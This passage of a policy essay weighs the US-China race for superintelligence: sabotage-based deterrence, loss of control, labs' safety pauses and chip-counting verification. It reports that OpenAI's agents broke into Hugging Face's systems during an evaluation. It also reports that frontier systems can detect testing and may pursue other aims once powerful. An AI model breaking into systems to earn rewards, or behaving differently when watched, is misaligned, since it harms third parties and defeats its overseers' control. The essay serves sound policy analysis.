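B would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. If A continued its project, B could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. To keep the system stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals can't disable them without a major attack.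 They compare the approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because both aim to prevent a project from succeeding, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND found a weakness in this, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If A stops its project, it loses the project. If A continues and B disables it, A also loses the project, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth V to A, and B detects and disables the project with probability q. Leaving aside what the project costs, B can deter A only by adding a further penalty K, where

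K > V × (1 − q)/q

B has to threaten more violence when its intelligence is worse. If V is 100 and q is 0.9, a penalty of about 11 is enough. If q is only 0.5, the penalty has to be 100, as large as the prize.

The rival state might have poor intelligence about the leader's progress. Satellites can see a data centre but not what it's computing, and a better algorithm can't be seen from outside at all. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a runaway research loop could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before the rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about the long run, because better methods and training spread over many sites would eventually leave the rival without an obvious target.

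Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at AI research done with no human involvement. But labs hand over this work to AI gradually, so even their own managers might not know exactly when they had crossed that line. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can survive some vagueness. They note that American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example is weaker than it looks, because a power outage is obvious to everyone, while B would have to judge a secret research project.

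Critics worry most about escalation. If the leading state can protect its data centres from hackers and saboteurs, missiles are its rival's only remaining way to attack them. The rival might fire at the wrong building because it misunderstood what was being trained there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining decisive superiority.

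Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that a state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage even if the strategy had no name. But Hendrycks is defending his own proposal, in a magazine that belongs to the research centre he directs. Neither he nor his critics can show that governments would stay on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. The dispute matters little for the thesis about compute, because A can't assume that B will leave its lead alone, whether sabotage works as a stable deterrent or starts a war.

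### When the winner loses control

A could also win the race and lose control of the AI it built. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, consider this the gravest danger of racing. Developers can reward an AI for how it behaves in training, but they can't easily tell why it behaves that way. A system that behaves well in tests may pursue different aims once it has real power, and frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, as evidence that AI already breaks rules to earn rewards.

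It is uncertain whether a superintelligent system would turn on its owners. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. But the risk counts directly against premise 4, since a state that can't control its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and, if it wins, a 90 percent chance of keeping control of the system. It then has a 45 percent chance of ending up with a superintelligence that obeys it. If it cuts safety work, its chance of winning might rise to 67 percent while its chance of keeping control falls to 65 percent. Its chance of ending up with a superintelligence that obeys it would then be about 44 percent, slightly lower than before, and the chance that it builds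 one nobody controls would rise from 5 to 23 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this problem is worst in the scenario Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. A short lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly, but that is also when people have the least time to check each new system before it builds the next.

### Would a longer lead buy caution?

Aschenbrenner also sees this danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on safety at the critical moment. Anthropic agrees that a close race would push companies to release models faster and make governments reluctant to regulate. It calls the advantage it hopes for in 2028 "breathing room", though that passage is about setting the rules for AI. The simplest models of a race support their view, since a leader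 with a wide margin has less reason to neglect safety.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would have to want to use its lead this way. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it opposes regulation. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes China will let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Permanent tyranny is also a risk under an American monopoly, which could help someone seize power at home.

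The labs' conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how they use a lead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only with better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

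These pauses show that companies can slow down without a lead of one or two years. Chinese models were then about six or seven months behind, and a two-week pause uses only about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. But the companies paused because their own systems had misbehaved. Most pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and nobody knows whether making a superintelligence safe would take weeks or decades.

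A lead over China also doesn't protect an American lab from its American competitors. If OpenAI stops for six months, Anthropic or Google can overtake it however few chips China has. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge in February 2026 and would no longer commit to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That supports the view that a lead makes caution easier, but the lead that matters to a company is the one over its nearest rival. To let American labs slow down without falling behind each other, Washington would have to restrain all of them at once, and chip controls on China don't do that.

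### Counting chips

An agreement between the two governments could give both time, if each could check that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues say that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Chips are easier to count, because inspectors could record their serial numbers and visit data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that chips could report their location and that AI could help with the inspections, so that inspectors learn whether a site's owner is following the rules without learning the owner's secrets.

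Existing chips would be the first difficulty. Suppose the two countries banned training runs that use more than 100,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to build six clusters of that size, and nobody outside China knows exactly where those chips are. Inspectors could track chips made after the agreement much more easily, but only if Beijing let them into its factories. American controls make tracking harder by encouraging Chinese labs to replace Nvidia's chips, whose sales Washington can trace, with domestic ones that it can't.

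Any fixed limit on compute would gradually stop working as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep the same capability out of reach. For training runs of the same length, the limit would fall from 100,000 H100s to about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips but would be very unlikely to find every room with 400. Counting chips could therefore make an agreement verifiable for several years, but probably not much longer.

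Some cooperation doesn't require counting anything. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share ways of controlling AI for the same reason, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

The official talks are still at an early stage. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In November the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

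The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. Limits on compute would require much more trust, because each government would have to show the other where its most valuable data centres are and what they can do. If states were threatening to sabotage those data centres, they could use inspectors' reports to choose targets.
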